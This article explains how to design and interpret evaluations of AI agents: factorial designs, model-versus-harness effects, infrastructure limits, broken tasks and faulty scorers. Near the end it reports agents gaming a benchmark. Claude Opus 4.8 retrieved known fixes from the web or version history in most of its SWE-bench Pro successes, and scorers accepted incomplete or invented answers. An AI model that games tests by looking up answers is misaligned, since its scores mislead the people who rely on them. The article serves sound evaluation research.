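In the one-at-a-time design, the evaluator compares eight runs with a change to the eight baseline runs, without using the runs that test the other three changes. The variance of the estimated effect is s²/8 + s²/8 = 0.25s². In the half-fraction, every comparison uses all 40 runs, 20 with the change and 20 without, so the variance is s²/20 + s²/20 = 0.1s². The one-at-a-time design would need 100 runs to match that precision. Keeping the total at 40 runs but giving the baseline twice as many as each other cell lowers its variance only slightly, to about 0.225s².

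One-at-a-time testing estimates the effect of a change at the baseline, while the half-fraction estimates its average effect over several settings of the other changes. A developer who plans to ship today's agent with only one change needs the first estimate and may have no use for an average over agents that nobody will deploy.

Averaging a variable's effect across conditions also requires its settings to mean the same thing in each condition. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) varied reasoning effort for both Codex and Claude Code, but interpreted its effect separately for each agent. "High" effort in one may not match "high" effort in the other.

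Estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many runs. With 40 runs in a balanced full factorial, the difference between a change's effect with and without a second change has a variance of 0.40s², compared with 0.10s² for a main effect, where s² is the variance among runs of the same configuration.

### Effects that a design cannot separate

The half-fraction saves runs at the cost of some distinctions, as the simulator study by Ho and colleagues shows. Their agent writes input files for GEOS, a program that simulates processes such as the underground storage of carbon dioxide. They tested four additions to Claude Code:

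- Retrieval (R), a tool for searching the simulator's documentation by meaning
- The stop hook (S), which blocks the agent from finishing until its files are valid
- A validator (X), the same check as a tool that the agent may call while it works
- Memory (M), a short sheet of simulator terms and conventions in the prompt

Ho and colleagues chose a half-fraction design over one-at-a-time testing because R and S might help only in combination. They tested the eight combinations with an even number of additions. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the agent's files match a reference and is averaged over three runs of 17 tasks.

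| Additions | Score | R and S both on or both off? | X and M both on or both off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | Yes | Yes |
| R, S | 0.857 | Yes | Yes |
| X, M | 0.921 | Yes | Yes |
| R, S, X, M | 0.885 | Yes | Yes |
| R, M | 0.885 | No | No |
| S, M | 0.919 | No | No |
| R, X | 0.893 | No | No |
| S, X | 0.917 | No | No |

The evaluator estimates the interaction of R and S by subtracting the average of the "no" rows from the average of the "yes" rows, which gives −0.010. The same subtraction estimates the interaction of X and M, so the two interactions are said to be aliased. The result could reflect either interaction, or two larger ones that partly cancel, and repeating the eight combinations would not show which. The design also aliases the interaction of R and X with that of S and M, and the interaction of R and M with that of S and X.

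The design therefore cannot identify the case that motivated it, because the results would look the same whether retrieval and the hook helped only together or the validator and memory did. An interaction between the hook and the validator is more likely, since both run the same check and having one should make the other less useful. The design cannot separate that interaction from one between retrieval and memory, because a single estimate covers both.

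The half-fraction estimates main effects free of interactions between pairs, although each is still aliased with the three-way interaction among the other additions. Retrieval lowered the score by 0.037. The other main effects were +0.011 for the validator, +0.008 for memory and −0.008 for the hook. The spread between runs implies a standard error of about 0.009, so only the effect of retrieval is clearly larger than the noise.

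Ho and colleagues added a ninth combination (S, X and M), which averaged 0.911. The main effects alone predict about 0.923, but with a standard deviation of 0.018 over three runs, the shortfall is weak evidence for or against interactions. Running the remaining seven combinations would complete the factorial and make it possible to estimate each pairwise interaction separately.

Half-fractions lose less information when there are more factors. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of training small language models, ran 16 of the 32 combinations of five switches. Each interaction between two switches has its own estimate, aliased only with the three-way interaction of the other switches. Attributing the estimate to the pair assumes that the three-way interaction is small.

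These calculations also assume that s² is the same in every combination, which was not true on ten harder GEOS tasks. Claude Code without additions averaged 0.720 with a standard deviation of 0.081, while the agent with the hook and the validator averaged 0.781 with a standard deviation of 0.002. Much of the variation without additions came from one run that produced an unreadable file and scored zero. The additions mostly prevented rare, severe failures, so looking only at average effects would miss how much more consistent they made the agent.

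### Two faults in ComtradeBench

ComtradeBench's harness did the models' work, and its scorer graded only form. Zhang and colleagues repaired these two faults separately and then together. Their new harness left the model to retry failed requests, remove duplicates, drop summary rows and submit the records. Their new scorer compared the submission with the true set of records and computed F1, the harmonic mean of the share of submitted rows that are correct and the share of true records that the agent submitted.

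Seven models attempted one task involving duplicate records, with five seeds for each combination of model and harness. Both scorers graded every run, so differences between their scores cannot come from run-to-run noise.

| Harness | Model | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Each of the seven | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| New | Claude-Fable-5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| New | Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
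| New | GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| New | Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| New | GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| New | GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| New | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Repairing the scorer alone left every model tied, because with the old harness all seven models submitted identical files on every seed. If an evaluator had tried this repair first and then restored the old scorer because the ranking hadn't changed, they would have kept a serious fault.

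Replacing the harness with one that left decisions to the model separated the models' scores, but the old scorer misgraded their submissions. Llama received 0.523 for submissions with no correct records, while GPT-5 received only 0.768 for perfect ones. The gap between Claude-Fable-5 and Llama was 0 at the start, 0 with only the scorer repaired, 0.379 with only the harness replaced, and 1.000 with both changes. If the effects of the two changes were additive, the final gap would have been 0.379, so the remaining 0.621 is due to their interaction.

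The old and new scorers never ranked two models in opposite orders, but the old scorer got the size of the gaps wrong and reported differences between models that had all done the task perfectly. With the new harness, the old scorer would still have identified the four successful models on this task, so replacing the harness alone was a partial fix.

Five runs per cell are too few for precise estimates. GPT-4o's score of 0.400 could be two perfect runs and three failures, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85% for its true success rate. In a follow-up with 30 runs, it succeeded 14 times. Every run began by requesting page 0 from a service whose pages start at 1. The successful runs then tried page 1, while the failed ones kept repeating the bad request. The result for GPT-4o-mini may also be specific to this task, since its average over a wider set of five tasks was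 strong.

The new harness also changed several things at once, so a zero could mean that the model handled faults badly or that it could not write out the final file. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues built a half-harness that turned the pages and wrote the file, leaving the model to decide only whether to retry or skip after a fault. In 120 episodes, no model ever chose to skip. The runs therefore did not measure how well models make that decision, and more runs of the same kind would not have helped. Measuring it requires a choice that varies and options that lead to different results.

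They then limited the number of requests, and the models skipped 38 times in another 120 episodes. In half of these episodes, faults escalated as the agent progressed and part of the request limit was removed midway. These conditions lowered the share of records that the three tested models retrieved by 0.046 to 0.087 compared with constant faults. The share fell by 0.096 for a script that always retried, so most or all of the models' drop may simply reflect having fewer requests. The drop also depended on how many spare requests remained after the cut. For Llama, it fell from 0.087 with none to 0.008 with four. With no spare requests, no choice could prevent the loss, and with four, a poor choice had almost no effect. Running simple scripts that always retry or always skip before testing any model would reveal such conditions with little compute.

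The faulty scorer also affected Zhang and colleagues' test of their preregistered hypothesis that escalating faults harm agents more than constant faults of the same average severity. Under the old scorer, GPT-5 did worse by 0.011 with escalating faults (p = 0.034), which met the registered criterion for confirmation. Under the new scorer, the same runs showed practically no difference.

### The dispute over asking one question at a time

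In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) argued against changing one variable at a time. Writing about agricultural trials at the Rothamsted research station in England, he rejected the common advice to investigate one question at a time, because a single question often can't be answered until the experimenter has dealt with another. In ComtradeBench, for example, changing the scorer could reveal nothing about the models while the harness did their work. Factorial designs are also more precise, as described above, because every run contributes to every comparison.

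In *One-at-a-Time Plans* (1973), the statistician Cuthbert Daniel defended changing one variable at a time when effects are several times larger than the random error of a single run. The experimenter can then learn from each run and use the result to choose the next one, whereas a factorial design gives its full results only after all the runs are complete.

Later defenders of one-factor-at-a-time experimentation compared methods by how much they improve an engineering system, rather than how precisely they estimate effects. In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003) studied an adaptive version in which the experimenter changes one factor at a time, keeps each change that improves the result, reverts the others, and stops after trying each factor once. They simulated this rule and standard fractional designs on 66 measured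 outcomes from 27 published full factorial experiments, and mapped the expected gains by the amount of random error and the strength of the interactions. A companion paper, *How One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation Can Lead to Greater Improvements Than Orthogonal Arrays*, reports that the adaptive rule does better on average under some conditions. One reason is that it tests each change in the presence of those already kept, so it can benefit from an interaction without estimating it.

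Liu's 32 scores from seed 42 show how the rule would work on an agent. If the developer starts with no components and tests tools first, the score rises from 0.047 to 0.284. Adding any other component then lowers the score, so the rule reverts each addition and finishes after six runs with tools alone, the best of the 32 combinations. If the developer instead tests memory first, followed by tools, structured reasoning, reflection and planning, the rule keeps the first four and finishes at 0.213. Choosing every component with a positive main effect in the full factorial gives tools, structured reasoning and reflection, which scored 0.271. Depending on the testing order, the adaptive rule can therefore beat selection by main effects with less than a fifth of the runs, or do clearly worse.

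Noise makes the rule less dependable. In the memory-first order, the developer keeps structured reasoning because the score rises from 0.180 to 0.183. Scores for a single combination typically varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between seeds, so that decision was close to random, and every later step depends on it.

Liu argues that adding one component at a time is unreliable, but the published scores contradict the mathematics example used to support this. Liu claims that the search stops at tools alone, with an accuracy of 0.220, because no single addition helps. In fact, adding reflection raises accuracy to 0.330, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.430, the best result. The dependence on order in the question-answering task is stronger evidence for Liu's position.

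The adaptive method suits a developer who wants a better agent quickly, when effects are large enough to see in a few runs. It is a poor way to explain why the agent improved, because each comparison holds only for the components the agent had at the time.

Testing every combination is often impossible, and research on ordinary software suggests it may be unnecessary for finding faults. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failure reports from several kinds of software. Most failures depended on one or two factors, and none required more than six. Testers therefore often choose a small set of runs that includes every pair of settings at least once. For four on/off changes, five runs are enough: one with everything off, and four that each turn off a different change and keep the other three on. One-at-a-time testing also uses five runs, but it never turns on two changes together.

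Covering every pair can reveal a fault but doesn't estimate its size, and it works best when a faulty combination fails every time. If two harness changes together make the airline agent fail 30% of its bookings, a single trial of that combination still has a 70% chance of succeeding. Nine independent trials would reduce the chance of missing the fault to about 4%.

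## Separating the model's effect from the harness's effect

A crossed experiment applies a factorial design to the two main parts of an agent, the model and the harness. Every model runs in every harness, on the same tasks and with the same time and compute limits. The evaluator can then compare models in the same harness and compare harnesses running the same model.

### Splitting the variation in scores

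Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, crossed five models with five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. The models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so the researchers could run them all on their own machines under the same conditions. Each pair attempted 107 medical tasks three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. The tasks were of four types: clinical calculations, questions about long patient histories, data workflows and hospital administration in a web browser. For each type, Wang and colleagues write the average score of model m in harness h on run σ as

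ȳ_mhσ = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhσ

- μ is the average over all models, harnesses and runs.
- α_m is the model effect, which is the model's average over all harnesses and runs, minus μ.
- β_h is the harness effect, which is the harness's average over all models and runs, minus μ.
- γ_mh is the interaction, the difference between the pair's average score and μ + α_m + β_h.
- ε_mhσ is the run-to-run residual, the difference between one run and the pair's average.

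Because every pair has the same number of runs, the total variation in scores equals the sum of the squares of the last four terms over all runs. Each term therefore accounts for a definite share of that variation.

Suppose an airline tests two models in two harnesses and gets these success rates, in percent:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Model B | 66 | 70 | 68 |
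| Average | 63 | 75 | 69 |

The model effects are +1 for A and −1 for B, and the harness effects are −6 for harness 1 and +6 for harness 2. Without an interaction, A would score 69 + 1 − 6 = 64 in harness 1. It scores 60, so the interaction for that pair is −4. The interaction is also −4 for B in harness 2, and it is +4 for the other two pairs.

Model B leads by 6 points in harness 1, and model A leads by 10 in harness 2. Model A's lead over model B is twice the model effect minus twice the interaction in harness 1 (2 − 8 = −6), and twice the model effect plus twice the interaction in harness 2 (2 + 8 = 10). In a two-by-two table, the models therefore swap rank whenever the interaction is larger in magnitude than the model effect.

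If each model-harness pair ran twice, scoring 2 points above its average once and 2 points below it once, the model would account for 2% of the variation in scores, the harness for 63%, the interaction between them for 28% and run-to-run differences for 7%. The airline's choice of model would still matter despite the 2%, because with harness 2 it changes the score by 10 points.

On average over the four types of task in MedicalHarness, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and run-to-run differences for 18%. The harness mattered most for questions about patient histories, where its share was 25%, or 40% with the interaction included. On the data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run differences accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model.

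Run-to-run differences also inflate the interaction, because an average of three runs still contains some noise. With M models, H harnesses and S runs of each pair, noise alone would produce an apparent interaction share of about

(M − 1)(H − 1) / (MH(S − 1)) × the run-to-run share

if the noise is similar for every pair. For MedicalHarness, this is 16/50 × 18%, or about 6%, so roughly half of the reported interaction could be noise. On the data workflows it comes to about 13%, and the reported interaction was 14%.

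The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty. Wang and colleagues found that no harness was best for every model and type of task, but the leading harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and task type. In both, the leader was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B. The other changes of leader are weak evidence that different models need different harnesses.

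### How a harness changes the score

A harness can affect how often the agent finishes with something the scorer can grade, and how good that work is. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues separate the two by measuring how often a run ends normally with a gradable result, whether or not the result is correct. They call this the valid completion rate. If runs that end any other way earn nothing, then

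average score = valid completion rate × average score of the valid runs

If an airline agent finishes 80% of its runs properly and averages 0.75 on those runs, its overall score is 0.60, with the other runs counted as zero. An agent that finishes every run properly and averages 0.60 gets the same score but needs a different fix. In one set of experiments, models did not always solve the most tasks in the harness where they finished most reliably.

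On the medical calculations and patient histories, harnesses mostly affected whether the agent answered at all. With the model Qwen3.6, for example, the harness ZeroClaw hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations. For a given model, answer rates differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points, but on the questions the model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

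*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe interaction between a model and a harness. It ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks that needed no images or other media. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 out of 100 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In the Goose runs that the researchers inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, 68 of them to a tool for reading files. Goose has no such tool, and other models read the files through its command line instead. Qwen did well in OpenCode and most other models did well in Goose, so the low score came from the combination.

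Those calls can explain at most about 13 points of the 39-point gap. They occurred on 33 of the 261 inspected tasks, and the 13 points assume that Qwen scored zero on all 33 and would have earned full marks without the calls. In other runs, Qwen found the information it needed but never wrote the required files.

The interaction between a model and a harness may also depend on the type of work. In *When Agents Fail*, some pairs finished more reliably on one benchmark than the model's and harness's separate averages predicted, but less reliably on another. An evaluator who finds that a model suits a harness on software repair should therefore check again before relying on the pair for customer service.

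### A preregistered comparison

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published four predictions before collecting any data. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which typically require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The study used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and compared three harnesses:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools
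- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the same model takes turns planning, acting and judging the result
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt

Five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each question, made 6,255 planned runs, of which 5,907 finished without a technical error. The predictions fared as follows:

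| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more between harnesses on Level 1 | Held: Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a gap of 23 points |
| The strongest models would show smaller gaps than weaker ones | Rejected by Starace: the largest gap on Level 2, 28 points, was for Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1 | Held on Level 2 for Anthropic's models but not clearly for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 |
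| Planner-then-executor would do better on questions with attached documents | Failed: one of ten comparisons supported it, and that result disappeared in a robustness check |

The test of the last prediction was weak because only 16 questions had documents attached, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly in ReAct.

The 28-point gap depends on how the analysis treats runs ruined by a software defect. During the study, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own library could not read. This ruined 314 runs, all with Anthropic's models in the two harnesses that use planning. On Level 2, Opus answered correctly in 144 of 258 runs in ReAct and 180 of 258 in Planner-Actor-Rater, where the defect ruined 43 of the remaining 78. Counting those 43 as failures gives a gap of 14 points, and excluding them gives 28. If Opus had answered all 43 correctly,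 the gap would have been 31. On Level 1, excluding the ruined runs instead reduced Opus's gap from 13 points to 3.

Counting the ruined runs as failures attributes a fault in Anthropic's software to the harness, but excluding them could make the planning harnesses look too good. The error arose in long runs, after the testing software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the conversation, and questions that need long runs may be harder.

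The ReAct harness also had different tools. Starace used a standard version without changes, and it had a web browser where the other two had web search, and no text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the tools as well as the way the harness organises the work. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools. Comparing only those two on Level 2, without the ruined runs, the published counts give these gaps:

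- Haiku 4.5: 26 points
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 11 points
- GPT-5.5: 4 points
- Sonnet 4.6: 3 points
- Opus 4.7: 1 point

Opus went from the model most sensitive to the harness to the least sensitive. The evidence against the second prediction therefore comes largely from the harness with different tools. The cleaner comparison fits the prediction better, although it rests mostly on Haiku. Yao and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Even their best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully completed between 23% and 32% of tasks, depending on the harness.

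The GAIA study may show a change in rank like the one in the airline example. On Level 2, Opus ranked below both Gemini and GPT-5.5 in ReAct. In Planner-Actor-Rater, it ranked above both if the ruined runs are excluded, but still below both if they count as failures.

### Why studies disagree about which matters more

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often causes at least as much variation as the model when the models are similarly capable. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 software-repair tasks in three versions of one harness. The minimal version did not retry failed tool calls, summarise old history or check the agent's work. The full version did all three. Moving from the minimal to the full version raised success rates by 8.5 to 13 points, while models in the same version never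 differed by more than 5 points. On average, the variance across harness versions was 7.8 times the variance across models.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, conclude that the model matters more than the harness. They tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, running each model in its maker's harness and in a shared one called Terminus-2. After they adjusted for the difficulty of each benchmark, the estimated model effects spanned 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 5.2 times the 0.087 span of the harness effects.

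The two ratios are on different scales. Variance uses squared differences, so a variance ratio of 7.8 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.8 between typical differences in score. A range also tends to grow with the number of items, and Shi and colleagues compared eight models but only four harnesses.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models whose scores on a coding leaderboard were within 0.8 points of each other. Shi and colleagues used models ranging from the small GPT-5-nano to the leading models of early 2026. A study with very unequal models will find a large model effect regardless of how much the harnesses matter.

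Dropping a few models from other studies shows how sensitive the answer is to the choice of models. The table applies the decomposition to published average scores. The remainder combines the interaction between model and harness with any noise left in the averages. The GAIA rows exclude the runs that the software defect ruined.

| Scores | Models | Harnesses | Model share | Harness share | Remainder |
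|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, models of similar ability | 3 | 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| GAIA Level 2 | 5 | 3 | 75% | 13% | 13% |
| GAIA Level 2 without Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Harness-Bench | 10 | 7 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Harness-Bench without its two weakest models | 8 | 7 | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Haiku was by far the weakest model in the GAIA study, and removing it makes the harness look more important than the model. Using fewer models had the same effect in MedicalHarness. On questions about patient histories, the variance across harnesses was 0.64 times the variance across models when all five models were included, and 1.45 times when only the three that Wang and colleagues treated as their main models were included.

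The choice of harnesses matters in the same way. An evaluator can make the harness effect larger by including a deliberately bare version, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues did, or smaller by repairing weak harnesses before the test, as Wang and colleagues did. ZeroClaw normally withdraws the agent's tools after about 11 rounds of use, so they raised the limit to 200 to let it complete the tasks. That was reasonable for comparing how well the harnesses can work, but a hospital that installed ZeroClaw with its normal settings might see a larger difference between harnesses.

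Shi and colleagues also could not estimate every interaction between model and harness, because their main experiment ran Codex only with OpenAI's models and Claude Code only with Anthropic's. It therefore did not test how well a Claude model works in Codex. In a later test on 82 difficult tasks, they ran six models from other makers in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 solved 23 tasks in Codex and 16 in Terminus-2, while Kimi K2.6 solved 5 in Claude Code and 7 in Terminus-2. Each task ran once per configuration, so Kimi's two-task difference may be due to chance.

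*Stop Comparing* limits its claim to models of similar ability, which makes the model effect small from the start. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the leaderboards they used to judge similarity depend on harnesses too. But the claim still applies to a common situation, because buyers and researchers often compare the few models at the top of a leaderboard. On SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a shared harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in the shared harness.

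Their evidence that rankings change is weaker. They compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and the order changed in six of nine cases. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one success in 200 trials. In the clearest reversal, GLM-5.1 was 2.5 points behind Kimi K2.6 in the middle version of the harness and 5 points ahead in the full one.

None of these studies gives a general figure for the model's share of the variation, because that share depends on the models, harnesses and tasks tested.

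### Which harness to use for which question

To rank models, an evaluator should run them all in the same harness, which Zhang and colleagues call a locked-harness protocol. Mixing harnesses can change the ranking. In the 82-task test, GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 when both ran in Terminus-2 and when each ran in its maker's harness. But GPT-5.5 solved 16 tasks in Terminus-2 and Opus solved 17 in Claude Code, so comparing those two runs would have put Opus first.

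A shared harness can still favour the model its developers had in mind. Running the models in a second harness, preferably from a different maker, tests whether the ranking holds. The smallest such design has two models and two harnesses. The evaluator should report the ranking in each harness as well as the average. In the airline example, model A has the higher average, which would mislead anyone who has to use harness 1.

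A buyer choosing a product can compare complete systems without separating the two effects, but the best choice depends on what counts as success. Yao and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Code had the highest average score, which includes credit for partly finished work. OpenClaw fully completed 26% of tasks at about 1.0 cent per task, compared with 24% at about 1.7 cents for Claude Code. If a half-finished booking change is useless to the airline, the share of tasks fully completed matters more than the average score.

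Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching harnesses to models improves results. They chose the best harness for each model on some tasks, then measured performance on others. Compared with using one harness for every model, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points but left the average score almost unchanged. The benefit was much smaller than the largest gaps between harnesses might suggest.

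Estimating the best performance a model can reach calls for a third approach, because a harness that is fair to every model may be far from the best for any of them. The evaluator tries several harnesses, improves each one, and takes the highest score. This score is a lower bound, since a better harness may exist. Comparing two models this way also requires similar effort on each, because otherwise a gap in their scores may partly reflect the difference in effort. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and less on the others.

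Taking the highest of several scores also favours lucky results. Suppose seven harnesses are equally good for a model, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest score will be about 2.7 points too high on average. The evaluator can remove this bias by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring the model's performance with it on another.

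## Failures and successes caused by the test setup

A difference between two scores is evidence about the agents only if the agents caused it. The airline agent might fail a booking because its machine ran out of memory, or pass one because it found the answer key on a web page. The table lists the main causes other than the ability being tested, and how to check for each.

| Cause | Usual effect on the score | Check |
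|---|---|---|
| Crashed machine or failed service | Lowers it | Log why each run ended and compare error rates between conditions |
| Limit on memory, processors or time | Lowers it, more for some agents than others | Repeat the test with looser limits |
| Broken task | Lowers it | Run a known correct solution in the same environment |
| Faulty scorer | Raises or lowers it | Grade answers already known to be right or wrong, and grade the same answer twice |
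| Answer the agent can look up | Raises it | Read the trajectories, then close off the source and run the test again |

### One limit with two effects

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's scores on the benchmark didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the machines. The leaderboard's system let tasks exceed the recommended amount briefly. Anthropic's system shut down a task as soon as it went over, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that was going well.

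Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on this difference. The company ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount (1x) to no limit.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
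| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score changed little because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no limit, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of that gain came from runs that did not crash at 3x. Agents with more memory could install large packages and run heavy test suites. On one statistical task, some models start by installing the standard Python data science packages, which uses up a tight memory limit before they have written any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

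Raising the limit therefore removed noise at first and then changed what the benchmark measured. Anthropic could separate these effects because it tested intermediate settings and recorded infrastructure errors as well as scores. An evaluator who tested only the two extremes would have seen a 6-point gain but could not have separated the effects, even though only one variable had changed.

The exact point where one effect gives way to the other is uncertain. The 2-point difference could be real despite its p-value of 0.40. Anthropic found effects in the same direction, but of different sizes, in its other models. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cut-off, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

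Time limits can also change a comparison between harnesses. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the failed trials on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench ran out of time. With GPT-5.4, the harness Codex scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2 under the standard limits. Allowing 32 times as long closed most of that gap, and with GPT-5.4 mini it shrank a 30-point gap to 5 points. A crossed experiment at the standard limit would correctly show that Codex does better, but much of its advantage is speed, which still matters to an airline whose customers are waiting on the phone.

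### Broken tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, review by language models and attempts to exploit its scorers before release. Within months, Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 16 of them the scorer did not match the instructions, in 12 an outside dependency such as a software package or web page had changed, and in 8 the environment or its resource limits interfered with the task. Some tasks had more than one defect.

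The simplest check is to run the reference solution, a known correct answer, in a fresh copy of the environment. If the reference solution fails, an agent's failure on that task is weak evidence about the agent. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this check to find tasks that had broken since release, because cheaper language-model auditors often disagreed about which tasks were broken. They also raised tight resource limits, aiming to give the reference solution and the scorer at least 1.5 times what they needed.

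A scorer can accept the reference solution and still reject other correct ones. Repairing the tests for one task raised the average pass rate from 5% to 80%. Another repair lowered the pass rate from 53% to 37%, because a faulty build had left the scorer with no correct answer to compare against, so it had passed wrong outputs. Across 19 agents, the repairs moved individual scores by up to 12 points and leaderboard positions by up to three places. The overall order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958, so the defects weakened claims about how much an agent can do more than they changed the broad ranking.

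### What OpenAI's percentages refer to

OpenAI audited two software-repair benchmarks in 2026, and the percentages it published have different denominators. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers examining each problem. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI first ran an automated filter on all the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then reviewed the flagged tasks in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task.

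| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks judged defective | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% or 87.1% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Reviewers found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 Verified problems they examined, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The figure for Pro was roughly 30% of the whole benchmark, so Pro looks worse on that measure even though its headline figure is lower. The comparison is uncertain because the reviewers did not examine the 362 Verified problems that o3 solved consistently, which makes 16.4% a minimum. The 59.4% rate cannot be extended to those problems, since reviewers chose the 138 because a strong model had trouble with them.

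The most common defect in Verified, found in 35.5% of the reviewed problems, was tests that required a detail missing from the instructions. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't describe. The Pro audit found both problems, along with misleading instructions and tests so weak that incomplete fixes passed.

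OpenAI also reports that the best model passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were defective, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 defective ones. The agent review found that weak tests were the problem in only about 30 tasks, so the model must have met hidden or misleading requirements on at least 26 others, whether by guessing, remembering the original fix or looking it up. OpenAI has withdrawn its advice to use the benchmark.

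### Testing the scorer

Audits of failed runs miss runs that were wrongly scored as successes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorted 150 recorded failures into agent failures, scorer errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence. It could not estimate how many successes were wrongly scored, because its sample included no recorded successes.

*Veritas* (2026) tested scorers by giving them altered answers. For the software benchmark DeepSWE, it removed one block of changes from each correct fix. The incomplete fix still received full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. Evaluators using this method have to confirm that the missing block mattered, since some changes are cosmetic. On MCP-Atlas, where a language model does the grading, regrading the same answer changed the verdict on 72 of 500 tasks, and the grader rejected a correct answer expressed in different words on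 47 tasks. Similar tests with deliberately wrong data would have revealed that the ComtradeBench scorer accepted invented records.

### Answers the agent can find

Many software benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the fix may be on the public web or in the project's version history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works for the coding-agent company Cursor, measured how often agents look up the fix. A language model reviewed 731 SWE-bench Pro trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, without being shown which runs had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix. The agent found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and in the version history in 9%.

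Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except for downloads from approved package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

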